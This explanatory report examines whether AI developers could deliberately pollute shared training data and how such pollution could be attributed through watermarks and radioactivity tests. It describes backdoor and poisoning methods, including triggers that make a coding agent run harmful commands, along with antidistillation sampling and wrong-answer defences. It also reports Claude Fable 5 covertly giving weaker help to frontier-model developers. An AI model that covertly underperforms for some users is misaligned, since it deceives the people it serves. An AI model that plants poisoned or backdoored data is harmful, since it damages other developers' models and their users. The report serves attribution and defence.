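# Attribution and Deterrence of Deliberate Training-Data Pollution by AI Developers

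## What is deliberate training-data pollution, and what must attribution prove?

Deliberate training-data pollution is text that someone places in public sources to degrade the language models that other developers train on it. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous number of examples how to continue a passage of text. The companies that build the largest models compete, but they draw much of their training text from the same public web pages, code repositories and shared datasets. One company could in principle spoil this training-data commons for the rest. Holding that company to account would require attribution, which means establishing which model wrote the text, which company placed it and whether the company intended harm.

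### How web text reaches a model

Training begins with collecting text, usually starting with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages in bulk. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at more than 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month. The archive omits pages that require a login, including much of social media.

Raw crawl data is full of duplicates, menus and spam, so developers filter it. Some publish the filtered data for others to use. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) as an example. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered open dataset, keeps about 1% of the original crawl. That is still about 3.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

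In pretraining, the model predicts each token in this text from the ones before it and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning then uses much smaller sets of examples to turn the raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that developers usually curate those sets privately. Someone who can only post on the public web therefore mainly reaches pretraining.

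Developers also use distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments on "subliminal learning", where a student model picked up its teacher's preference for owls from data unrelated to owls. Filtering the data did not prevent this. The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so it would probably work poorly against a rival that pretrains its own.

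Several developers use the same sources because few sources are large enough. By the usual rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs some 20 trillion tokens, and even DCLM-Baseline is much smaller than that. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset, and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compared open multilingual datasets and found the largest overlaps among those derived from Common Crawl. Two of these, C4 and CulturaX, share 9.16 billion tokens of Arabic alone. These datasets are all open, whereas commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so how far their sources overlap is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A polluter would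 presumably train on the same sources too, and would need some way to keep its own polluted text out of its models.

Most text added to the web never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comment sections by inserting simulated comments into archived web pages and running the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3. About 3.4% of the sampled pages carried comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far survived the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%. That share of Common Crawl is still more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). Text in automatically placed advertisements, unlike comments, did not get through, because the extracted page text does not include it.

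### Pollution and its neighbours

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes thousands of plausible programming tutorials whose code contains subtle mistakes, expecting its rivals' crawlers to collect them and its rivals' models to write worse code. The case has three features: the developer puts the text into the commons on purpose, targets other developers' models, and aims to make those models worse. Three more familiar practices each lack at least one of these features.

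By-product synthetic text is model-written text that reaches the commons through ordinary use, such as a roofing contractor's home page written by a chatbot. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages in the last snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited, after correcting for detector errors by using pages from before 2022 to measure how often each detector flags human writing. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before. It ranges from 11.6% on the web's best-connected sites to 27.5% on the small sites at its edge. Because model-written text is so common, showing that a machine wrote a page is almost no evidence that anyone meant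 harm by it.

Outsiders who plant backdoors act deliberately, but they usually want control over a model's users, not to make the model worse in general. A backdoor is a behaviour planted through training data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a criminal group might try to make a coding assistant run a harmful command whenever its input contains a certain phrase. Hu and colleagues built small models with backdoors like this and found that the behaviour survived clean fine-tuning. In their most successful set-up, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The 4-billion-parameter models with planted text averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one. A developer could use the same technique on a rival's model, and that would count as pollution because of who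 used it and why.

Unlike pollution, training a model on the answers to a public mathematics test inflates the developer's own scores and leaves everybody else's data alone. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller et al., 2024) distinguishes malicious developers, who deliberately use test data to raise their scores, from "honest-but-negligent" ones, who fail to keep it out. Both can end up with the same test questions in the training set, so only their purpose distinguishes them. The same difficulty arises with pollution.

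### How much text it takes

Earlier research on attacks through pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. Even 0.1% of a large model's data is an impractical amount of text, which suggested that larger models were safer from these attacks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and, in the main comparison, 6 to 260 billion tokens of data. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents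 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues' well-known finding that a few hundred documents can backdoor a model is limited in scope. Their models wrote gibberish when given the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. They did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic fine-tuning, and in a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Hu and colleagues have since filled part of that gap for models up to 4 billion parameters. Neither result shows that a few hundred documents can make a rival's model generally less capable, which is what a polluting competitor would most likely want.

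General ability seems to depend on the share of bad text and not on the count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage on clean text through perplexity, a score that rises as a model predicts text less well. Write ε for the share of harmful tokens and Δ for the relative rise in perplexity compared with a matching clean model. Their measurements roughly follow

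Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the data, and both drift with model size and training time. If the training objective changed smoothly with ε, the exponent a would normally be 2. A well-trained model sits at the bottom of a valley, where a small push sideways raises the error only by the square of the push. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues trace this to the heavy tail of rare but informative examples in natural text.

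Reducing the polluted share ε from 1% to the 0.00016% used in the 13-billion-parameter experiment divides it by 6,250. The damage falls by the same factor if the exponent a is 1, and by a factor of about 39 million if a is 2. This is only a rough indication, because 0.00016% is far below the shares that Halder and colleagues tested, but with either exponent a few hundred documents would have no measurable effect on general quality.

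Mohri and colleagues go further and find that large models can tolerate a good deal of junk text in their training data. They took a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and added either random strings or documents with the words shuffled, with up to eight times as much shuffled text as original text. The smallest models got worse, but the gap closed with larger models and longer training, and a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of the shuffled additions than without them. However, they tested how good a model could become regardless of computing cost. The junk did hurt at small computing budgets, so a polluter might still cost its rivals money. They also concede that false text that looks just like good text could do harm, and a competent polluter would probably not use random strings.

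*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides contrary evidence, though it also suggests that substantial harm requires a large share of junk. The study continued the pretraining of finished models on mixtures containing short, popular posts from Twitter/X, which it counted as junk. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on a science reasoning test was 72.1% with no junk in the mixture, 71.2% with 20% junk, and 57.2% with only junk. When junk was defined by the posts' style and content instead, scores held up until the mixture was entirely junk. The study used only about a million tokens of each kind of text, so it is weak evidence about pretraining on trillions.

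A polluter could also make a model wrong about one subject, a middle course between planting a gibberish trigger and causing a general decline. Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one company over a competitor (Airbus and Boeing, for instance) at between 0.001% and 0.1% of training tokens, and the models' preferences shifted. Fine-tuning removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million retained less than 15%. This looks like the most realistic option for a polluter, because the text can be ordinary prose and the damage may not show in an average score.

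Model collapse is a different kind of damage again, and one that needs no culprit. The term describes the degradation of models trained over and over on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the finding its best-known form in *Nature* in 2024, in a paper that later work on recursive training, such as *Break Step* (2026), still cites. Xie and Hu express the mechanism as a mixture. In each round t the training data is

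D_t = (1 − λ_t) × D_0 + λ_t × p_t

where D_0 is human-written text, p_t is the output of the current model and λ_t is the synthetic share. Every model under-represents rare things a little, so the next one trains on text with fewer of them, and the loss compounds. With no human text at all, the output eventually shrinks to a single repeated outcome.

How alarming this is depends on λ. Xie and Hu write that even a small synthetic share can set off collapse and that the process is generally considered irreversible, but their survey also reports that adding real data in every round can hold off collapse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) summarises later work as finding that the outcome depends on how the synthetic text is produced and how much human text remains. The claim that a small synthetic share can set off irreversible collapse fits the closed loop much better than the web, where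 human writing continues to accumulate. For attribution, the existence of collapse matters more than its speed, because it gives a developer an innocent explanation when a new model disappoints after training on recent web text. Xie and Hu likewise distinguish poisoning, which has an adversary with a goal, from collapse, which is drift.

### What attribution must prove

Accusing a company of pollution involves three claims: that a particular model wrote the text (authorship), that the company placed it (placement), and that the company meant harm (intent). Each claim can be true even if the next one is false.

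An investigation tends to start with authorship, since the text may be the only evidence available. But authorship alone is weak evidence of who is responsible for the pollution. Customers of a commercial model can post whatever it writes for them. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, without the developer's knowledge; *From Tokens To Agents* lists Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1 as examples. A careful polluter might also avoid its own model by hiring people to write or using a competitor's model. In the latter case, good evidence of authorship would implicate the wrong company.

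Proving who placed the text requires evidence from outside it, such as who held the account, who paid for the website or who instructed the contractor. Proving intent is even harder, because a company may publish thousands of mediocre machine-written tutorials just to attract visitors from search engines. This may degrade its rivals' models and is perhaps careless, but it is not deliberate pollution if the company didn't aim to harm them.

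The accusation requires all three claims to be true, so investigators must multiply their confidence in each. Suppose they are 90% confident that a certain model wrote the text. If it did, they are 70% confident that its developer placed the text, and if both are true, they are 50% confident that the developer meant harm. Their confidence in the whole accusation is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%. Strong evidence of authorship cannot make up for weak evidence of placement and intent.

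Investigators can make three kinds of error. A false alarm is mistaking something else for deliberate pollution, such as a wave of poor machine-written travel pages. Model-written or model-edited text appears on about a quarter of crawlable pages, so there are many chances to make this mistake. A missed detection is overlooking real pollution, which is easy when the affected model scores as well as a clean one on standard tests, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. Misidentification is blaming the wrong party for real pollution. It can happen by accident or through a false flag, in which the polluter makes the pollution look like another developer's work. Requiring stronger proof before accusing anyone reduces false alarms and misidentifications, but it also leaves more real polluters unaccused.

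## Has any AI developer done this?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI developer polluting the training-data commons to harm its rivals. This is only modest evidence that nobody has tried, because a polluter would want to keep it secret. Developers have built some measures to stop other companies from copying a model through distillation, and researchers have studied others. Some of these measures are designed to produce text that is bad to train on. They differ from pollution mainly because the developer sends the text to its own users instead of posting it on the public web.

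Poison Fountain, a protest campaign that began in January 2026, openly tries to spoil public text by asking website owners to serve corrupted text to the crawlers that collect training data. Its anonymous organisers say they work at AI companies, but there is no public evidence that any employer directs the campaign. The corrupted text is also available to every developer's crawler, so it gives no company an obvious advantage.

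### Decoy tools in Claude Code

The closest known case at a company came to light by accident. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released an update to its programming assistant, Claude Code, and mistakenly included a debugging file that pointed to the program's source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the leak covered nearly 2,000 files, and outside developers had copied them and begun to analyze them within hours.

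Claude Code sends the user's requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. The model also receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions and describes the tools it can use, such as one for opening files. The code includes a setting that, when on, makes Claude Code send the server an instruction to add descriptions of tools that do not exist. The setting's name mentions antidistillation, and commentators thought it was meant to spoil the data of anyone who records the traffic to train a competing model.

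That interpretation is plausible, but it is less clear how the decoys would work. The server adds them after the request leaves the user's computer, so someone recording traffic there would see only their effects on the model's replies, such as an attempt to use an imaginary tool. A student model trained on many such replies might learn to do the same. No public test seems to have measured whether this happens.

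The code shows that Anthropic built the feature for sessions in its own command-line program. It does not show whether Anthropic ever switched the feature on, because the company controlled the setting remotely. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) lists the decoys among the defences that providers have deployed, but it appears to rely on a commentary about the leak, not on evidence of use. A feature's presence in the code is weak evidence that it was used. Axios reports, citing an Anthropic spokesperson, that the files contained dozens of switches for features that looked finished but had not been released.

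The same spokesperson blamed the leak on human error in packaging the update and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data. The statement did not mention the decoys, and Anthropic does not appear to have explained them since.

Another feature in the leaked code replaces some of the text the model writes between tool calls with a summary. In the leaked version, this applied only to Anthropic's own staff. A summary is a milder defence than a decoy because it withholds some information from a copier without adding anything false. It is also a common defence. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI shows users only summaries of some models' reasoning.

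If Anthropic did use the decoys, it deliberately sent out text that would make a copier's model worse. That would match two of the three features of pollution, the harmful aim and the target. It would lack the third, a public channel, because the decoys affected only the traffic between Anthropic and users of its program.

### What Claude Fable 5 does with suspected copiers

A press report that a later Anthropic model does something more drastic seems to be mostly wrong. In June 2026 the technology news site Techzine covered Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba had copied Claude on a large scale. It added that Claude Fable 5 conceals how it reaches its answers and is "deliberately unhelpful" when faced with a distillation attempt. The concealment claim has some basis, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, shows users summaries of its models' reasoning. Techzine gives no source for the claim about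 unhelpfulness.

Anthropic's own account is different. According to its *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate programs that check for certain kinds of requests, including distillation attempts. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. Customers who connect their own software to the model receive a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted for the same fallback.

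Coverage of the launch is consistent with this. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the handover to Opus 4.8, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's promise to inform users whenever it happens. All of these accounts rely on information from Anthropic, so they establish what the company says it does, but they are still better evidence than an unsourced sentence in the press.

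Techzine may have confused the distillation measure with a separate safeguard, which was hidden. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the original version of the system card, which Anthropic later revised. In that version, Fable 5 would give weaker help to people developing frontier language models (the most capable ones), for example with training infrastructure or specialised chips. It would do so without telling them, through changes to the prompt or to the model itself. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In the same passage, Anthropic contrasted this safeguard with its visible measures against distillation, so even the original text does not support Techzine's claim.

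Researchers objected within hours of the model's release on 9 June. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic soon apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. In the revised system card, Anthropic confirms that the first version of the safeguard altered the model's capabilities while it was running, and says that flagged requests now go to an Opus model, as they do for distillation.

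This is the nearest thing to a confirmed case of a developer covertly giving its competitors something worse than they asked for. It wasn't pollution, because it gave them poor advice rather than damaging their training data. Anthropic's stated motive was to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, not to harm them commercially. Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. People disagreed about Anthropic's intent even though it had published the policy and its reasons.

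*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had wanted secrecy. The company argued that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it and it has to be robust, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. The same reasoning would apply to most covert measures against rivals. Since companies have a practical reason to hide these measures, the public record could look sparse whether they are rare or common.

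### How well spoiled answers work

Neither of the Anthropic cases comes with a measurement of how much a copier would suffer. Research on antidistillation provides some. When a model writes, it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has predicted. Antidistillation sampling, a well-known method from 2025, shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would teach a student model badly. In simplified form, the chance of drawing token x is proportional to

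p(x) × e^(λ × h(x))

where p(x) is the token's normal probability, h(x) is an estimate of how much training on it would hurt a student, and λ sets the strength of the shift. The developer cannot see the copier's model, so it uses a stand-in student to make the estimates.

Suppose the model has two candidate words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the estimated harm h is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With λ = 0, the probabilities don't change. With λ = 0.5, the second word's weight rises from 0.4 to about 0.66 and its probability from 40% to about 52%, making it slightly more likely than the first. Over a long answer, such changes make the text worse for honest users as well as for copiers.

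Libon and colleagues report that, on a set of school mathematics problems, moderate strengths of the method cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's own accuracy by 20%. For a commercial product, that is a large loss in the teacher's accuracy. The defence may also protect less than it seems to, because they found that fairly small changes in their assumptions about what a copier could do reversed their conclusion about whether it worked.

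A cruder approach is to give wrong answers some of the time. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. Jiang replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts with plausible wrong ones, then trained the student on the resulting set. The last column of the table shows how much of its mathematics accuracy the teacher itself lost, which is the harm to honest users.

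| Wrong answers | Student, mathematics | Student, code | Student, chat (out of 10) | Teacher's loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| 5% | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 3.8% |
| 15% | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 12.8% |
| 30% | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% |

The mathematics test has 500 problems and the code test has 164, so chance could easily move either score by two points. The wrong answers therefore had no clear effect on the student's mathematics or code, though its chat score fell slightly and steadily. With 30% wrong answers, honest users lost nearly a quarter of the teacher's accuracy in mathematics, while the copier lost almost nothing.

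Withholding information lowered the student's mathematics score more than falsifying it did. When Jiang removed the reasoning from the teacher's answers and left only the results, the student's score fell to 31.4%. But the teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, so no developer could sell that model to people who need mathematics.

These results come from a single pair of models in the same family (Alibaba's Qwen), and a student from another family might suffer more. The student was also a capable model before it saw any of the teacher's answers, which probably helped it withstand the wrong ones. But Jiang tested only the simplest copier, which doesn't try to clean its data. A more careful copier would presumably lose even less.

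A copier can also follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained student models on answers that antidistillation sampling had altered at three strengths. The altered answers made the students worse at first, but after reinforcement learning, those from the low and mild settings had almost caught up with a student that had learned from normal answers. They also did better than a student that had skipped distillation.

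Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and it cut the teacher's performance by 86%. The low and mild settings cut performance by 10% and 30%, and Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a company would accept even 10%. Their experiment tested only mathematics, on very small models (the student had half a billion parameters). Spoiled answers might do more lasting harm in subjects such as history or law, where a program cannot easily check whether an answer is right.

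The student models in both experiments trained directly on spoiled answers, in a far higher concentration than a polluter could hope to achieve on the web, and their performance mostly held up. This suggests that scattering wrong answers across public pages is a poor way to make a rival's model generally worse. But antidistillation is held back because a developer that spoils its own answers disappoints paying customers, and a polluter wouldn't have that problem. It could fill anonymous websites with text as misleading as it liked without any customer noticing, though the text would still have to get past its rivals' filters.

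### From private channels to the commons

A developer that spoils its answers to a suspected copier has a reasonable defence. The copier chose to collect those answers, usually against the developer's terms of use, and can avoid the harm by stopping. Spoiled text on public pages would also harm companies that have never used the developer's model, along with universities and hobbyists who train on the same pages. These groups have not consented and often could not tell which pages to avoid. The two practices seem quite different morally, though whether either is lawful is a separate question.

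The defence gets weaker when the developer cannot tell who is copying. Jiang points out that a request made for distillation looks the same as an ordinary one. A measure that acts on individual requests will therefore affect some honest customers by mistake, and one that alters every answer will affect all of them. If the measure is hidden, those customers will rely on the spoiled answers.

Some customers will also publish the spoiled answers, probably without knowing that anything is wrong with them. The answers then join the by-product synthetic text that every developer's crawlers collect, so a measure aimed at one copier also reaches other developers.

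The amount of altered text that reaches the web depends largely on how many answers the developer alters. Fable 5's hidden safeguard was not meant to spoil training data, but it is an example of a narrow measure, since Anthropic expected it to affect 0.03% of traffic. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contain model-written text. If Fable 5 had written all of that text, which is unrealistic, with one answer on each page, and users had published weakened answers as often as normal ones, weakened answers would appear on 0.24 × 0.0003, or about 0.007%, of pages.

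Even at this exaggerated share, weakened answers would probably be harmless. Graf and colleagues shifted models' preferences with planted text at comparable shares, but all of their text pushed in the same direction. Weakened answers would only be slightly less useful than they should be, on a few technical subjects.

If a developer applied antidistillation to every answer, by contrast, any answers its customers published would carry the alteration, and a popular model could spread it over a noticeable part of the web. The effect on other developers' models might still be small, for the reasons the experiments suggest. The developer would also risk collecting its own altered text. Anthropic, for example, trains its models partly on public web pages that its own crawler gathers.

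Visible measures largely avoid this problem. A refusal gives the user nothing to publish, and a fallback to Opus 4.8 produces an honest answer from a weaker model. The risk to the commons comes from normal-looking text that a developer has secretly made worse.

It therefore makes sense to draw the line by who will foreseeably train on the text, as well as by who received it from the developer. A developer that spoils its answers to one flagged account is taking a private measure, even if a few of those answers leak. But if it spoils the answers to millions of customers, knowing that they publish many of them, it comes close to pollution even if it never posts any itself. It could still claim, perhaps truthfully, that it only wanted to stop copying. An investigation would find that the developer's model wrote the harmful text and that its customers put it on the web, so any finding of intent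 would depend on what the developer knew about where its answers ended up.

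## Can watermarks show which developer's model wrote the injected text?

A watermark can provide strong evidence that a particular developer's model wrote a long, unedited text, but only if the developer marked the text and someone with the secret key runs the test. Watermarks are much less useful against a deliberate polluter, which can switch off its own mark or publish text that carries a competitor's.

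A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers cannot see it, and it survives copying and pasting because it is in the words themselves.

### How a green-list watermark works

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the green-list watermark in 2023, and much of the later research builds on it. It works as follows:

1. Before the model chooses each token, the software combines the few tokens before it (often two) with the secret key to produce a number.
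2. The software uses this number to split the model's vocabulary into a green part and a red part. The same key and preceding tokens always give the same split, while another key gives an unrelated one.
3. It raises the scores of all green tokens by a fixed amount, δ, and the model then draws a token as usual.
4. To test a text later, a detector uses the key to repeat every split and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model.

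Suppose the model has written "The weather today was cold and", and the next word has a 60% chance of being "grey" and a 40% chance of being "overcast". Only "overcast" is green. Raising its score by δ multiplies its weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2, so its probability rises from 40% to about 83%. After different words, "grey" might be green instead, so the watermark doesn't favour a fixed set of words that a reader could notice.

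The watermark is strongest where the model has several plausible next words. After "2 + 2 =", the model might give "4" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "4" is red, the watermark raises a green alternative only from 0.1% to about 0.7%. Mathematics, factual statements and code therefore carry weaker watermarks than essays.

The detector turns its count into a score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens tested, G is the number of green ones and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. So z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the count expected by chance.

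Take a page of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green (γ = 0.5). Chance would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. An unmarked page would score that high about once in 90,000 times. (The normal curve behind this figure is an approximation, and the exact binomial calculation gives about one in 75,000.)

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the fixed boost with a knockout tournament. With three rounds, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's normal probabilities, sometimes with repeats, and pairs them off. In each round, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every candidate a 0 or a 1. Candidates with a 1 beat those with a 0, ties are settled at random, and the final winner becomes the next token. The detector checks whether the text's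 tokens have more 1s than expected by chance. Because every candidate is drawn from the model's own probabilities, the method rarely selects a word that the model would hardly ever use.

### What a match on one page is worth

With a false-match rate of one in 90,000, a detector run on a billion unmarked web documents would flag about 11,000 of them by chance. If a polluter had also planted 1,000 marked pages among them and the detector found every one, only about 8% of the flagged pages would be the polluter's. A stricter threshold of 143 green tokens out of 200 would bring the expected number of false matches below one, but the detector would miss more of the marked pages.

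Commercial detectors may use much looser thresholds. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* reports OpenAI's own tests of its watermark, textGrain. With a target of 1% false matches, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. A 1% false-match rate would produce 10 million false matches in a billion unmarked documents.

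It would therefore be reckless to accuse a company based on single pages found by searching the whole web. A match is much stronger evidence when investigators first choose the pages for another reason, such as the harmful claims they contain, and then test them. If they test 100 such pages at the threshold of 130 green tokens, they should expect about 0.001 false matches.

They can also pool the pages. A 200-token page with 110 green tokens has a z of 1.4, which is unremarkable. Ten such pages together have 1,100 green tokens out of 2,000, which gives a z of about 4.5.

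Pooling text can exaggerate the evidence for a watermark in two ways. First, copies of the same passage are not independent evidence, so the detector should count each passage only once. Second, pooling magnifies any bias in the key. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, explain that a fixed key may happen to favour common phrases, so that ordinary text has, for example, 50.5% green tokens instead of 50%. This adds only about 0.14 to z on a 200-token page, but it adds 10 in a pooled sample of a million tokens, which would look like overwhelming proof. Fernandez and colleagues guarded against this by trying 50 keys for each set-up, selecting the one that behaved best on unmarked text and checking its false-match rate on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

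Even when a watermark is matched correctly, the text may not have been injected deliberately. As more developers mark their models' text, more of the synthetic text that reaches the web through ordinary use will carry a mark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) also warns that the mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. At best, a match establishes authorship, which is the weakest of the three claims in an accusation.

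### Testing a model instead of a page

A watermark can also leave a trace in a model that trains on marked text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that such a model acquires a slight preference for the green tokens. They call this trace radioactivity, a term from earlier work on images.

To test whether a model has trained on marked text, a tester feeds it marked text and records which token it considers most likely at each position. The tester then uses the watermark key to check whether that token was green at that position. A model that has never trained on marked text should pick green tokens at the base rate γ, while one that has should pick them slightly more often. The difference is too small to notice in a short answer, but the tester can score hundreds of thousands of predictions. If the tester can only send prompts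 and read the replies, they have to score the replies instead, which makes the test less sensitive.

Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters write 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, totaling about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned a Llama 1 model of the same size on mixtures in which between 0% and 100% of the text was watermarked. The table shows the strength of the evidence as a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least that strong if the model had not trained on watermarked text.

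| What the tester can see | Tester has the marked texts used in training | Tester has only other marked texts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Only the model's replies | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p < 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% marked |

The test can wrongly implicate a model if the tester does not exclude text repeated from the prompt. Models often repeat phrases from their prompts, so a model given a watermarked prompt may copy green tokens without having trained on any. When Sander and colleagues tested a model that had not trained on watermarked text, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ before they excluded such repeats and 0.42 afterward, close to the expected 0.5.

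Further training weakens the trace but does not easily erase it. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model again on human-written text, the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *Leave No TRACE* (2025), which uses watermarks to detect training on copyrighted datasets, reports a rise from 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶ after further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples. Both results are still strong evidence. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that deliberate attempts to remove the trace weakened it more than ordinary further training did. In that experiment, the student model had acquired the mark from numerical scores alone, without seeing any of the teacher's text.

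Developers are mainly interested in radioactivity for catching companies that copy their models. *TextSeal* (2026) tests it for this purpose and finds that marked reasoning was about as useful to a student model as unmarked reasoning. A watermark therefore makes copying easier to prove but, unlike antidistillation, doesn't harm the copier's model.

The same approach can protect text that already exists. Fernandez and colleagues had models rephrase passages while adding a watermark, so that a publisher, for example, could later test whether someone had trained on its books. Most of their tests used passages of about 200 tokens from Dickens. In one rephrased scene from *A Christmas Carol*, the watermark had a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the meaning stayed close to the original. Longer texts had much stronger watermarks. For excerpts of 4,000 tokens, the p-values were around 10⁻¹⁹⁸ when the model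 rephrased 500 tokens at a time, but around 10⁻²⁵ when it rephrased the whole excerpt at once, partly because it tended to shorten the text.

Code was much harder to watermark. At a false-match rate of one in 1,000, the detector found almost none of the working programs that a 70-billion-parameter model had rephrased. When an 8-billion-parameter model rephrased programs and chose its words more randomly, the detector found 29% of the working ones, but 29% of all its programs no longer worked. A polluter that publishes programming tutorials with subtle mistakes would therefore leave most of its watermark in the explanations rather than the code.

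Fernandez and colleagues also ran the radioactivity test on a model that had never trained on marked text. With two versions of the green-list method, the p-values were 0.93 and 0.76, so the test correctly found no sign of such training. With WaterMax, another scheme, the p-value was 10⁻⁶, a serious false alarm. WaterMax writes several versions of each short passage and keeps the one with the most green tokens. Many models would naturally choose the same words, so a model that never trained on the marked text also appears to favor green tokens. Anyone who relies on a radioactivity test should therefore first check that it gives no false alarms on some models that haven't trained on marked text.

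### What a victim could learn

A developer that suspects pollution can inspect its own model, which is the more favourable case in the table. It probably also has its training data, so it can submit the suspicious pages directly to a detector and may not need the radioactivity test. The test adds some evidence that the model learned from marked text. This could help a developer with poor records, or a company that built its product on somebody else's open-weight model and never saw the training data.

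The test cannot show that the marked text did any damage. A model trained on recent web pages may also carry traces of several developers' marks, picked up from text those developers' customers published. And the polluted text may be too scarce to detect. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model with 250 documents, whose share of the training text was 1/6,250 of the smallest marked share Sander and colleagues tested. Sander and colleagues also tested only fine-tuning, not pretraining.

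The larger obstacle is that the victim cannot tell green tokens from red ones without the key, so it has to ask the company it suspects. That company could refuse, or run the test and misreport the result. It is unlikely to hand over the key, because anyone who has it can write text that carries the mark. An online detector would be enough for checking pages, though the victim might not want to send its training data to a competitor. The more sensitive radioactivity test requires someone with the key to score the model's predictions position by position, which a detector for ordinary text does not do.

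### Who marks text, and who can check

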